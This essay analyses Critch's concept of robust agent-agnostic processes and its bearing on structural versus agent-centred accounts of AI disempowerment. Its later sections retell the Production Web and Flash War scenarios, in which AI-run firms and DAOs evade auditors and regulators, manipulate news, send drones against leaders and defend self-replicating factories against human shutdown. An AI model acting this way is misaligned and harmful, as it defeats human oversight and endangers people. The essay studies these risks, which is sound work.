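# Robust agent-agnostic processes: does the idea join structural and agent-centred accounts of AI disempowerment?

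## Two ways to explain how humans could lose control to AI

A robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) is a process among many agents that tends to produce the same result even when it is disturbed or when the agents performing each step change. The term comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whose *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several stories in which humanity loses control of an economy or a war run largely by AI systems and then dies out, although no single person or machine is the cause.

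Researchers have explained in two ways how humans could lose control to AI. In agent-centred explanations, an AI system, or a person using one, had the wrong goal. Structural explanations attribute the loss of control to the arrangement of roles, rules, incentives and dependencies within which people and machines act, and they can hold even where everybody involved meant well. Critch, who wrote mainly for AI researchers, was concerned that those who study catastrophic risk gave structural explanations too little technical attention.

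### Explaining from goals

The main term on this side is alignment. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, use it broadly, for the problem of getting an AI system to behave well by the values of some other party, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano prefers a narrower definition. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he calls an AI system aligned with an operator when the system is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He also calls this property intent alignment, and in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) he described a system without it as misaligned.

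In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples in the belief that the employer likes them, but the employer prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, having tried to do what the employer wanted. If the assistant knew about the oranges and bought apples because the grocer pays a commission on them, the assistant would be misaligned, and more information about the employer's tastes would not help. Critch, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), separates intent alignment from impact alignment, which requires the system to succeed as well as try. The assistant who made the honest mistake is intent aligned but not impact aligned.

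Christiano concedes that the definition has weaknesses. It is unclear what it means for an AI system to "try" to do something. We cannot simply infer a system's goal from the objective for which its developers optimised it. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that humans aim at that. Even a perfectly intent-aligned assistant could cause harm because it knows too little about the world to see that an action has a bad side effect.

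The errand is a case of single-single alignment, the alignment of one AI system with one principal (the person or body it works for), leaving aside relations with other systems and people. The story doesn't depend on what would happen if every household in town sent an assistant to the shop on the same morning.

An agent-centred account explains catastrophe by an agent's goals, as it does the smaller case of the dishonest assistant. In Christiano's stock example, an AI system wants many paperclips to exist in the long run, humanity wants to flourish, and these goals conflict. The disaster would not have happened if the system had wanted something else, so the remedy is to get its goals right. The agent at fault can also be human. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that an AI system aligned with its users' goals still creates a substantial risk of catastrophic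 misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase this risk. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that alignment will be enough, but the explanation still depends on somebody's goals.

### Explaining from positions and incentives

Overfishing shows the other pattern. Suppose ten boats fish a lake where the stock can replace 100 tonnes a year. Each boat can land 15 tonnes, which is too little to damage the stock alone, but together they take 150 tonnes and the stock shrinks. An owner who stays ashore gives up a catch of 15 tonnes, and the other nine still take 135, more than the lake can replace. If that owner sells the boat, the buyer has the same incentive to fish. The owners empty the lake even though all ten want it to have fish in ten years.

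Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a model of much the same shape for automated systems that each push on a measurable target. Let $a$ be the level beyond which further pushing does harm, and let $\alpha_i$ be the amount that agent $i$ can contribute. The dangerous case is the one where

$$\alpha_i < a \ \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{but} \quad \sum_i \alpha_i > a.$$

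Past the threshold, each further gain on the target works against the real aim. Manheim's agents get into trouble because they fail to anticipate one another. The boat owners may anticipate one another perfectly well and still be no better off, because an owner who fishes less loses out and saves hardly any fish. A quota binding on all ten would work without changing what any of them wants.

Social theorists studied cases like this long before they considered AI. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young is a good example because she says explicitly what a structure is. Her *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003) tells the story of Sandy, a single mother with a steady job at a suburban mall. A developer has bought her building and plans to convert it into condominiums. Flats near the mall are few and expensive, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. Sandy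 spends her savings on a car so that she can live further out. After two months she finds a one-bedroom flat, but then learns that she must deposit three months' rent, which she no longer has. She now faces homelessness, although nobody in the story has behaved badly and one letting agent has gone out of his way to help her.

Young denies that this is bad luck, like a lightning strike, because a shortage of decent cheap housing is predictable in a city with those markets and planning rules. The shortage results from the normal actions of renters, lenders, brokers, developers, regulators and many others. Following the sociologist Peter Blau, she describes a social structure as a space of positions among which a population is distributed. These positions correspond to what this report calls roles (producer, regulator or leader), each of which different agents can fill. She also warns against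 treating the structure as separate from people, since it exists only in what they do. For example, families who move to the suburbs for better schools help to make those schools better. A structural explanation in Young's sense therefore explains why any agents in a given position face the same narrow set of options, without adding a second cause alongside the agents.

Competition narrows those options. Young's main case in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005) is the clothing trade, where big retailers rarely own the factories. Orders pass down a chain of importers, exporters and subcontractors, and the small firms at the bottom are often close to insolvency. A factory owner who wants to pay workers more can say, with some truth, that rivals would undercut the firm. Young thinks activists have good reason not to call for closures, because for each factory that shuts, two more are likely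 to open elsewhere. She still wants courts to punish abusive managers, but she argues that punishing them leaves the competitive pressure in place, and that everyone who takes part in the process shares a responsibility to change it.

Structural critics of technology apply this reasoning to machines. A device can do damage even when it works as its designers intended and its users mean no harm, because it changes people's incentives. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, mention the European railways before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables pushed governments towards fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. Historians dispute how much the railways mattered, but the mechanism is clear enough.

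### What humans would lose, and to how many powers

Disempowerment is humans' loss of effective influence over what happens to them, even if they keep formal authority. For example, a parliament is disempowered if it still votes but its votes no longer affect what the economy produces or for whom.

Critch and Krueger use a stricter notion, which they call prepotence. A prepotent AI technology would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and no group of humans could stop or reverse the change, even if all of them suddenly agreed to try. In one economic route they describe, autonomous corporations outcompete human institutions, spread into mining and other primary industries, and eventually sustain an economy without humans. Humans then have no leverage because they have nothing to trade.

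The condition about unanimous agreement distinguishes the two ideas. People may be physically able to halt something but fail to do so because nobody can risk stopping first. They have then lost effective influence even though the technology is not prepotent. Critch and Krueger note but set aside a related possibility, an extinction that humanity could have prevented at every step and did not, which is close to the central case for a structural explanation.

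Writers on the future of AI also distinguish a unipolar world, in which one actor dominates all others, from a multipolar one, in which there are several powerful actors and none dominates the rest. Agent-centred explanations correspond only loosely to the first, and structural ones only loosely to the second. Several AI systems with bad goals could divide the world between them, and structural pressure inside a single company can be enough to get someone killed.

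### Sorting AI risks by cause and by number

In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car struck and killed a person. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount, later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. They felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

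Most analysts at the time sorted AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, where a person uses it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both labels direct attention to the last link in the causal chain, the faulty system or the malicious user. With an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. They therefore add a structural perspective, which considers how AI changes the structure around it and how that structure shapes AI. For example, if better surveillance made one state's nuclear forces easier to find, that state might feel pressed to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. In the other direction, competition and office politics shaped the Uber car. To judge whether an explanation in terms of accident or misuse is enough, they ask whether better conduct by one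 agent would have cut the risk substantially. They think that in many situations the risk would stay about the same.

They offered the structural perspective as a complement to the other two. It could not be a separate third category, because an accident can have structural causes, as the Uber crash did. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), a later forum post written with Jess Whittlestone, concludes that it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, since one can examine any risk that way. Larger classifications have nonetheless made structural risk a separate category. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper with Dafoe among its many contributors, lists misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, while allowing that the four overlap. It leaves structural risks out of its technical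 plan because an AI developer can do little about problems that often require new norms or institutions.

Shah and colleagues describe structural risk in two different ways. In one place it is harm for which no single agent is at fault. In another it is harm that would not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. The Uber engineers were arguably at fault, yet other engineers under the same pressure might well have switched off the same brake. Critch's idea concerns this replaceability, which is different from blame, as Young's example of abusive factory managers also suggests.

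Critch and Krueger divide the field differently. They treat the relation between humans and AI systems as delegation and classify each case by the number of human stakeholders, then the number of AI systems: single/single, single/multi, multi/single and multi/multi. One person using one assistant is single/single. A stock market where rival firms run trading programs is multi/multi, and their example of what can go wrong there is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which grew out of interactions between such programs. An institution counts as a single stakeholder if it is organised well enough to act as one.

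Critch and Krueger argue that the single/single case will not last. Once one party can delegate effectively to one powerful system, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators also have reason to sell copies, and rival laboratories have reason to build their own. Critch and Krueger do not predict whether this will lead to disaster, and they recommend preparing for the multi/multi case either way. As a reason for hope, they cite the Montreal Protocol, which governments agreed in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered that CFCs damage the ozone layer. Writing alone a few months later, Critch was blunter and called progress on single/single alignment inadequate for ensuring existential safety.

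But counting the parties does not explain the outcome, since a quota can change how ten boats fish without changing their number. We need to know which arrangements push towards a bad result, what keeps them pushing, and whether it matters who fills the roles. Critch proposed the RAAP as an answer, and held that the agent-centred and agent-agnostic views are compatible, just as chemistry and biology are in describing the human body.

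It is unclear how much the new term adds. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* calls the avalanche idea, that many different actors might set off the same slide, "essentially the same idea" as Critch's. Critch had already claimed a difference, saying that Zwetsloot and Dafoe pay little attention to control loops, the feedback that keeps a process on course by detecting or penalising departures from it. But a biologist or an economist might reply that feedback which rewards fast producers and ruins slow ones has long been called selection pressure, the tendency of some kinds of agent or practice to grow or survive at the expense of others because of how they differ. It remains open whether one concept can serve both those who explain by goals and those who explain by structure, or whether it renames something that one of them already had.

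## What makes a process robust and indifferent to its agents

Critch's first example of a RAAP in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* is a group of people walking to a restaurant. Critch calls the process robust because if one walker gets distracted and wanders off, the others keep going and the stray takes steps to rejoin them. The walkers also change places on the way, and whoever is in front tends to choose the route while whoever is at the back tends to follow. The process is agent-agnostic because the group still arrives even though different people lead and follow at different moments.

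A process can be robust or indifferent to its agents without being both. A surgical team may recover from any interruption but be unable to operate without its one specialist. In a line of strangers passing buckets to a fire, anybody can stand anywhere, but the water stops if one of them walks away.

### What brings the walkers back

Critch thinks that robust agent-agnostic processes are probably robust because of control loops. The standard example is a thermostat. The sociologist Martin (2016), in *Field Theory and Self-Organization*, describes one that uses a strip of two metals that expand at different rates. As the room cools, the strip bends until it touches a plate and completes a circuit, which turns on a heater. As the room warms, the strip straightens and the heater turns off.

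On the walk, the distracted person acts as both the strip and the heater, because they see the gap and hurry to close it. They do this because they want to eat with the others. Someone who had joined the group by chance probably wouldn't bother. So the loop depends on what the walkers want, but not on which of them is in front.

Feedback is not the only thing that can make a result hard to disturb. If three of the ten boat owners on the overfished lake stay ashore, the other seven still take 105 tonnes a year, slightly more than the lake can replace, and the stock shrinks. Nobody has detected or penalised the three departures. The fleet simply had capacity to spare. If a fourth owner stays ashore, the catch falls to 90 tonnes and the fish survive. Critch's "probably" leaves room for such cases, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to stop a process, since spare capacity eventually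 runs out whereas a control loop pushes back. (Selection is a further source of robustness, if owners who fish less go out of business and sell to owners who fish more.)

Critch also wonders whether "resilient" would be a better word than "robust". "Resilient" would suit the walk, where the disturbance has an effect and the group recovers. It suits the lake less well, because the first three departures never threaten the result.

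He concludes from the walk that it is sometimes easier to keep one person away from the restaurant by talking the whole group out of going than by talking only that person out of it. He suspects the same is true of some processes that could lead to AI catastrophe, and that aligning or shutting down a particular system or company would not be enough and might even be harder than changing the structure of society. The idea of a RAAP implies that it would not be enough, but the claim that it might be harder depends heavily on the example. A few friends can quickly agree on another restaurant because they can all talk to each other at once, which thousands of firms in dozens of countries cannot do. The walk is hard for one person to stop but easy for the group to stop together, and the definition of a RAAP does not guarantee that other RAAPs are as easy to stop collectively.

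### Why Critch does not call the process an agent

A process that corrects departures from its course can look like an agent pursuing a goal. Critch gives an informal definition for readers who want to view it that way. An agent $R$ is a RAAP running on "host" agents $A_1, \dots, A_n$ if its cartesian boundary (the line between an agent and its environment) cuts across the boundaries of the hosts, and if it tends to keep functioning when somebody interferes with it at the level of one host. In the walk example, $R$ might include each person's feet and plans for the evening but not their jobs or debts.

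Critch says that treating the process itself as an agent might yield research ideas, but he advises against it when reading the post because he expects it to confuse more than it helps. He wants readers to look for control loops that aren't contained within any of the usual characters in stories about the future. Another reason for caution, which he doesn't give, is that the post's stories are meant to show a disaster that no single agent causes. If the process counts as an agent, then a single agent does cause the disaster, and a change of vocabulary has turned a structural explanation into an agent-centred one.

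The informal definition is also weaker than it may seem, because it covers interference with only one host at a time and leaves open what happens if somebody changes all of them.

### From rules to fields to processes

According to Critch, the structure of an interaction makes RAAPs more or less likely, however fast or slow the agents are. He therefore treats avoiding unsafe RAAPs, or ensuring safe ones, as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts from a desired result and looks for rules under which people pursuing their own ends will produce it. He summarizes the idea as "mechanisms cause fields, and fields cause RAAPs". He takes "field" from sociology, where it means roughly an arena in which the surrounding structure, rather than freedom or chance, explains what agents want and do.

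On the lake, the mechanism is the rule that boat owners may keep everything they catch. This rule makes the lake an arena where we can predict what owners will do from the fact that they own boats. The process is the yearly overfishing that follows. A quota changes the mechanism, and so changes the arena and the process too.

The slogan simplifies the sociology behind it. *Toward a General Theory of Strategic Action Fields* (Fligstein and McAdam, 2011) defines a field as a social order whose members interact with knowledge of one another and share an understanding of its purposes, its relationships (including who has power) and its rules. The rules are part of the field under this definition, so it is a little odd to say that they cause it. A field also has no fixed list of roles. The roughly 2,500 four-year colleges in the United States ordinarily belong to many separate fields, each made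 up of colleges that regard one another as comparable. If Congress threatened the tax status of all of them, they would become one field until the fight ended.

The step from fields to RAAPs is even more doubtful. Fligstein and McAdam do give positions a large role, with incumbents holding most of the influence and benefiting from the rules while challengers mostly conform and wait for an opening. But they also describe constant jockeying, and they think some people are much better than others at reading a situation and winning cooperation, an ability they call social skill. When a field is in upheaval, its purpose, positions and rules can all be open to change, so it would be rash to say that the result is the same whoever is involved. "Fields cause RAAPs" is plausible for settled fields, but much less so for fields that are still forming.

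Martin contrasts systems such as the thermostat, which hold a state steady against an outside environment, with fields, where order arises from the mutual relations of "free and largely interchangeable units", such as drops of water that attract their neighbours. Critch's account of RAAPs combines the control loop with the field. This raises a different difficulty, because the drops are interchangeable with each other by being alike, and that is no reason to expect the same pattern if half of them are replaced with oil.

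### Roles as the better explanation

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, whom Critch credits with input on the concept, explained it differently in the comments under the post (as tkgilbert). Gilbert applied "agent-agnostic" to settings where roles, such as producer and consumer in a market, explain the major decisions better than particular agents do. What a particular firm may do would not be enough to explain a multipolar failure. One would ask whether there are monopolies, where regulation fits in, whether the regulated firms are likely to capture their regulators and whether unions exist. In a second comment, Gilbert concluded that such a failure would most likely come through particular kinds of market failure, which might require new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms.

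Gilbert's version is a claim about which explanation is better, whereas Critch's definition concerns what would happen if the agents changed places. Usually a process that satisfies one satisfies the other. If any producer would have taken the same shortcut, the firm's role as a producer explains more than its identity does. But Gilbert's version is easier to satisfy, because roles can be the better explanation on the whole even where an unusual occupant would have acted differently.

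Gilbert also describes path-dependent behaviour, where early steps limit what can happen later. This is hard to reconcile with Critch's picture of many routes to the same end, because in a path-dependent process the route affects the end. The two are compatible only if the early steps don't depend on who takes them, so that anyone in the first producer's position would have started down the same path. Someone has to show this case by case, which is hardest for the first few decisions in a new industry, when there may be only two or three agents to compare.

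### Agnostic relative to which agents?

Critch doesn't specify which agents can be exchanged without changing the result. The definition that follows is this report's reconstruction, not his. Let an assignment $f$ put an agent from some class $C$ into each role of a process. The process is agnostic relative to $C$ if every assignment from $C$ gives the same result. Since Critch speaks of a tendency and not a certainty, a looser version is closer to his meaning. For a result $X$ and a small number $\varepsilon$, it requires that

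$$P(X \mid f) \ge 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every assignment } f \text{ from } C.$$

Robustness needs a similar qualification, because a process withstands some disturbances and not others. The group would keep walking to the restaurant after a distraction, but not after hearing that it had burned down. Robustness also depends on how precisely $X$ is described. "The group reaches the restaurant" stays true even if a different leader changes the route and arrival time. A result as vague as "the economy changes" would stay true under almost anything.

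If a process is agnostic relative to a class, it is also agnostic relative to every smaller class inside it. The claim therefore gets bolder as the class gets wider. Suppose $C$ contains only firms that always choose the most profitable option, and suppose that automating is the most profitable option whatever the others do. Then every firm automates, and exchanging one firm for another makes no difference. This is true but close to trivial, because the class already guarantees that its members will act alike. The assumption about profit does all the work, and an economist could have made the prediction without the concept of a RAAP. (The claim is less empty if the best choice depends on what rivals do, since even identical firms can then settle into different patterns.)

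Now let $C$ contain every competent agent, including those that care about humans and would give up profit for their sake. The claim is then that an economy staffed entirely by these caring agents would reach the same outcome as one staffed by profit-maximisers. That would be surprising, and the claim would need a good deal of evidence.

In the lake example, the result depends on which owners the class includes. If it includes only owners who fish whenever it pays, every assignment empties the lake. If it also includes owners who would stay ashore for the sake of the fish, this is no longer true, because an assignment with four of them saves the stock. Replacing three or fewer owners would have changed nothing, so somebody who tested the fleet by replacing one owner at a time would wrongly conclude that the owners' values don't matter.

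Critch defends a weaker claim than the boldest version. He says that the steps are only "somewhat" agnostic about who carries them out, and he describes two remedies, calling both valuable and "arguably necessary". One is to give all the agents suitably strong preferences against the marginalisation and extinction of humans. The other is to change the structure by reducing competitive pressure and introducing more cooperative ways of interacting. If changing the agents helps at all, the probability of disaster depends on which agents fill the roles, so the process is not fully agnostic relative to a class that includes agents with those preferences. If changing them is not enough, a substantial risk remains even when every role has a well-meaning occupant. Critch seems to believe both, which puts his claim somewhere between the trivial version and the bold one. Exactly where depends on how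 much changing the agents would reduce the risk, which the definition can't settle.

### Reshuffling, turnover and substitution

Critch describes RAAPs as playing out "irrespective of which agents execute which steps". At least three changes fit that phrase. The same agents can swap roles, new individuals of the same kind can replace the old ones, or agents of another kind can take over, as when software replaces managers in Critch's stories of automated companies. Evidence that a process survives one of these changes is weak evidence that it would survive another.

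The restaurant example shows only that the same people can swap roles. Everyone who leads has also followed, and all of them have agreed on dinner. It doesn't show that the walk would go on if strangers, let alone delivery robots, gradually replaced the walkers.

Aircraft carriers are a far better example of individuals being replaced by others of the same kind. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, spent time aboard several US Navy carriers, where a young crew launches and lands jets on a short, crowded deck. About every forty months, almost the entire crew turns over and all the officers move on to other duties, yet the ship keeps working at a high level. An officer with a special gift for some task may never perform it at sea again, so the organisation has to work without depending much on particular people.

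An aircraft carrier can keep working despite turnover because its crew is replaced continually, so there are always experienced people aboard to teach the newcomers. Chief petty officers, many with long service in one specialty, move among similar ships, and many officers and some of the crew have served on other carriers. Nearly everyone is both teacher and trainee. Little of what they teach is written down in a form that explains how the whole ship works. Rochlin and colleagues think the turnover even helps, since new officers question old habits and the crew has less chance to grow complacent.

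The ship can absorb a complete change of crew over forty months, but it could hardly do so in an afternoon. A major refit breaks the continuity, and the crew then needs weeks of practice before it can fly at full tempo. When the Navy shortened one carrier's preparation by just two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, with visibly higher risks to people and equipment.

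The Navy works hard to make its people interchangeable. Newcomers have been through the same basic schooling and live under the same ranks, regulations and codes of conduct, and those who stray too far from the norm soon become outsiders. A process can thus become agnostic by shaping whoever enters it, which is different from giving the same result whatever the entrants are like. The carriers therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if agents that didn't respond to naval training took over the deck.

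### RAAPs that protect people

The definition does not require the result to be good or bad, and Critch insists that some RAAPs are worth having. One of his examples is high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous technology at high capacity with very few accidents. They include aircraft carriers and some nuclear power plants and electrical grids, and Critch and Krueger had already recommended studying them. Critch says these organisations contain many beneficial agent-agnostic processes, with control loops that keep the processes going.

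One such loop operates on the flight deck. Rochlin and colleagues report that even the lowest-ranking sailor has the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations immediately in the right circumstances, without asking a superior, and isn't penalised for being wrong. Because anyone on deck can raise the alarm, detecting danger doesn't depend on one alert officer. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, lists this power to halt among the features of high-reliability organisations, along with job rotation, repeated retraining and close study of near misses. He wants AI systems to join the loop by watching the human team for overconfidence or inattention, and to be able to halt operations themselves.

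Dietterich also gives a case where a person's position matters more than who holds it. At 15 public events, face recognition helped the South Wales police catch 234 people with outstanding warrants, but it also raised 2,451 false alarms. Dietterich did not know the force's procedures but thought that staff who checked every alarm could make such a system reliable. An officer who has the same software in a body camera and is facing someone believed to be armed has no time to check. A more conscientious officer would have no more time, so the remedy is to keep the software out of that situation.

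Hazardous technology can produce a harmful RAAP as well. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that we should expect catastrophic failures in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, so that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. Critch adds that building such a system is itself a RAAP, because engineers often respond to the problems of tight coupling by adding more of it. This can happen without rivalry between firms, so competition is only one possible cause of a RAAP.

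Critch's other example of a good RAAP does rely on competition. Under the scheme that Clark and Hadfield propose in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), a government licenses several private regulators, which compete to sell their services to the companies they oversee. To keep its licence, a regulator must show that its methods achieve results set by the government. A later version, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), gives examples of such results, including public confidence in road safety and minimum levels of consumer access to credit. The regulators turn these goals into technical requirements. If one regulator fails and loses its licence, another can take its place.

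The licence is the control loop here. Companies might prefer to buy from whichever regulator asks least of them, and competition would then reward lax regulators unless there was a credible threat that they would lose their licences. There is some reason to worry about this, since Fligstein and McAdam find that bodies set up inside a field to oversee it, such as trade associations, usually protect the interests of its most powerful members. *Both eyes open* (2023) models a regulatory market for AI in which the regulators and the companies vary, and argues for "vigilant incentives". It assumes a single outside government that sets the regulators' incentives and has enough power to make every company that wants to deploy advanced AI use at least one regulator. The scheme may well be agnostic about who the regulators are, but not about who governs, since a government that sold licences to the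 highest bidder would get a different result from the same rules.

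## How the Production Web and Flash War stories work

The Production Web is Critch's story of automated companies that come to trade mainly with one another and stop serving humans. Critch published four versions of it on 31 March 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, along with two versions of a much shorter story called Flash War. The blogger Scott Alexander had already written about both ideas behind the Production Web. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) he collected cases where competition traps people in a system they all hate, and in *Ascended Economy?* (2016) he imagined algorithm-run banks lending to algorithm-run companies that sell only to one another. Critch went further by varying which actors take the steps in each version of the story.

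### Version 1a, step by step

In Version 1a, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing tech companies use it to build "management assistants". These analyse a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can also direct their staff itself and settle some disputes. It spreads through nearly every industry, replacing managers at various levels and sometimes chief executives. Companies that hold back begin to fall behind, so all of them face pressure to automate.

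The most automated companies also respond faster, handle more deals and negotiate more creatively. Over time they form a small economy that includes firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, and a new kind of "precision manufacturing" firm whose robots can build almost anything, given materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. Because these firms supply one another, they can eventually operate without input from other companies. One of them develops an "engineer-assistant" that writes software, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years, machines replace all the human workers at most of these firms, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

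The turning point comes when the Production Web no longer needs outside inputs, although life may feel much the same that day. From then on, humans have no economic leverage, as in Critch and Krueger's scenario of autonomous corporations.

Meanwhile, human oversight fails. The companies make deals faster than banks can process them, so they switch to purely digital currencies. Auditors then have no paper trail in human money to follow, and governments can't work out how the companies produce so much so cheaply. Lawyers can't easily show harm, because under antitrust policy's consumer welfare standard, harm roughly means that consumers are worse off, and consumers have plenty of cheap goods. Even the companies' boards no longer know whether the machines are serving people or merely appeasing them.

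By the time humans are sure that something is wrong, the companies' facilities are everywhere and well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to appease anybody, and less and less of what they do benefits humans. They use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans can't survive.

Competition explains most of this chain. It explains why firms automate and why they trade with whoever responds fastest. It is less clear that it explains the last step, where companies carry on producing while they ruin the land and water of the people they used to supply. Here Critch relies on what the companies are after. He says that each could loosely be described as maximising production in its sector, but that its true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters, tuned during the early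 boom in management software. (Critics objected that this makes the Production Web an ordinary story of misaligned AI.)

### Changing who does what

In version 1b, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. Tech companies sell a coding assistant, engineers use it to automate their own work, and some businesses have it write negotiating software to speed up their deals. A firm in the web later produces a "manager-assistant", which decides what to build next and gives instructions to the coding software. The story then continues as in 1a.

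Version 1c changes more, because the institutions that failed in 1a now resist. Some banks automate themselves to keep up with the flow of money, and the companies use those banks. Regulators demand regular, detailed reports on what the companies spend, how it serves their objectives and how those objectives will benefit society. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then loosen theirs too or lose significance. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but governments find no way to do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

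Events in version 1d unfold over months. On day 1 a fictional company called CoinMart launches a digital currency and releases free bargaining software, which developers use to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run on software and carry out their own contracts. Five DAOs exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 150 they have deals with almost every major company, helped by anonymous news sites that leak true information to make companies more willing to bargain. One DAO gives away solar-powered houses, reaching 100,000 a day by the end of the first year. Homeowners who might object to falling house prices get free cars and yachts.

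Early in the second year, three DAOs start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more every day until its resources run out. If every factory shut down after a single day, one factory would still have about 9.8 million ($5^{10}$) descendants in the tenth generation. Humans see the danger only after the factories have become too well defended to stop.

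| | 1a | 1b | 1c | 1d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated first | Management | Engineering | Management | Deal-making |
| Money | Digital currencies bypass banks | As in 1a | Banks automate | New digital currency from day 1 |
| Why oversight fails | No paper trail | As in 1a | Countries loosen rules to attract firms | Governments see benefits and act too slowly |
| Pace | Years | Years | Years | Months |
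| Pressure (fixed) | To produce and trade faster | Same | Same | Same |
| Ending (fixed) | Humans lose control, then die out | Same | Same | Same |

The table makes 1d look more like the others than it is. Its DAOs slant the news in their own favour, buy off opponents and send lethal drones to visit some heads of state while brokering a deal to abolish nuclear weapons. Pressure to trade faster may explain why the best bargainers do well, but it hardly explains their use of drones. With almost no changes, 1d could serve as a story in which scheming machines seize power. The three factory-building DAOs also avoid a fight by agreeing to divide the Earth and the space above it into three sectors, while the humans in the story fail to strike a bargain.

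Critch retold the story two years later with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023). In this version, the companies pursue a vague mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, which the software learned by imitating human business leaders. Competition is also harsher. Some companies insist on keeping human workers but can't match their rivals' prices, and eventually almost every company has either automated fully or shut down.

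The new version also leaves the ending open. Extinction, which ends all four earlier versions, is now one of several possibilities. Humans have to decide when and how to physically stop the web. At best, they manage a shutdown, followed by decades of economic dislocation and perhaps famine. At worst, they fight a war against the companies or die before they can organise a defence. This open ending is hard to reconcile with a line kept from 2021, according to which humans can no longer stop the companies.

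### Flash War, with and without people in the loop

In Flash War, Country A and Country B each develop AI to monitor other countries' arsenals, such as nuclear missiles or fleets of autonomous weapons, hoping to deter each other from attacking. In version 1a, both countries set their systems to retaliate automatically if they detect what looks like an attack, annihilating the enemy and its allies. Country A's system malfunctions and sets off a war that kills everyone. In version 1b, teams of people monitor the systems' output, under public instructions to retaliate in the same way. Country A's system gives one of the teams false information, and the result is the same.

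According to Critch, the two versions differ in the source of agency but share a RAAP, the deterrence of major threats with major threats. Deterrence seems to sustain itself much as competition does, because a country that stood down alone would be exposed to the other's weapons. But while competition pushes the economy steadily in one direction, deterrence can last for decades without a war, and the catastrophe also requires a malfunction.

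Critch accepts that one could call the war an accident, and that more reliable detectors would make it less likely. He adds that mutual threats are an essential cause too, as are distrust and the lack of any way to de-escalate. Some made-up numbers show why both matter. If a fatal malfunction has a 1% chance of occurring each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one in a century is

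$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

Halving the yearly chance reduces this to about 39%, a big improvement but still a terrible risk. A settlement that ended the standoff could remove the danger even without better detectors.

The claim that it makes no difference whether people are in the loop is more doubtful. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a satellite warning of incoming American missiles and reported it as a false alarm, which it was. A different officer might have passed the warning on as genuine. Version 1b therefore depends on operators who follow their instructions, and the process is agnostic only about which of these operators are on duty. But a government that wants its threats to be credible has a reason to choose such people or replace them with machines, so the pressure of deterrence might turn version 1b into version 1a.

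Critch thinks a slower war would give people more chances to make peace but wouldn't guarantee survival. Two sides could reluctantly keep building deadlier robots to target each other's citizens and leaders until nobody was left.

### Two ways to state the cause

Critch offers two explanations for the outcome of the slow Production Web stories, 1a to 1c. In the agent-focused explanation, the combined behaviour of many agents destroyed humanity, with each playing a significant part and none being the primary cause. In the agent-agnostic explanation, competitive pressure to produce more led to processes that gradually excluded humans, first from controlling the world and then from existing.

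Neither explanation relies on a malicious actor, so even the agent-focused one differs from the usual story of a single AI system with a bad goal. The agent-focused explanation is complete once it lists the companies, banks and ministries involved and what each one did, but that list wouldn't tell us whether other companies would have done the same. The structural explanation implies that they would have, as long as the pressure to produce remained. This makes it more useful to someone planning ahead, who doesn't yet know which companies will be involved, but it is also a stronger claim and needs more support.

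Critch says that support comes from competitive pressure, which he treats as a control loop that favours faster production and eliminates slower processes, "such as humans". On this view, the outcome is the same whether managers or engineers are replaced first, and whether banks automate themselves or lose their business to automated rivals. We could predict that machines will replace people in these jobs without knowing the order, and we could try to weaken the pressure instead of tracking each company.

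### What a retold story can show

The four versions illustrate what it would mean for an outcome to be the same whoever takes the steps, but they are not evidence that it would be, because Critch chose the result of each change rather than observing it as an experimenter would. In 1b and 1c he keeps the final paragraph of 1a word for word.

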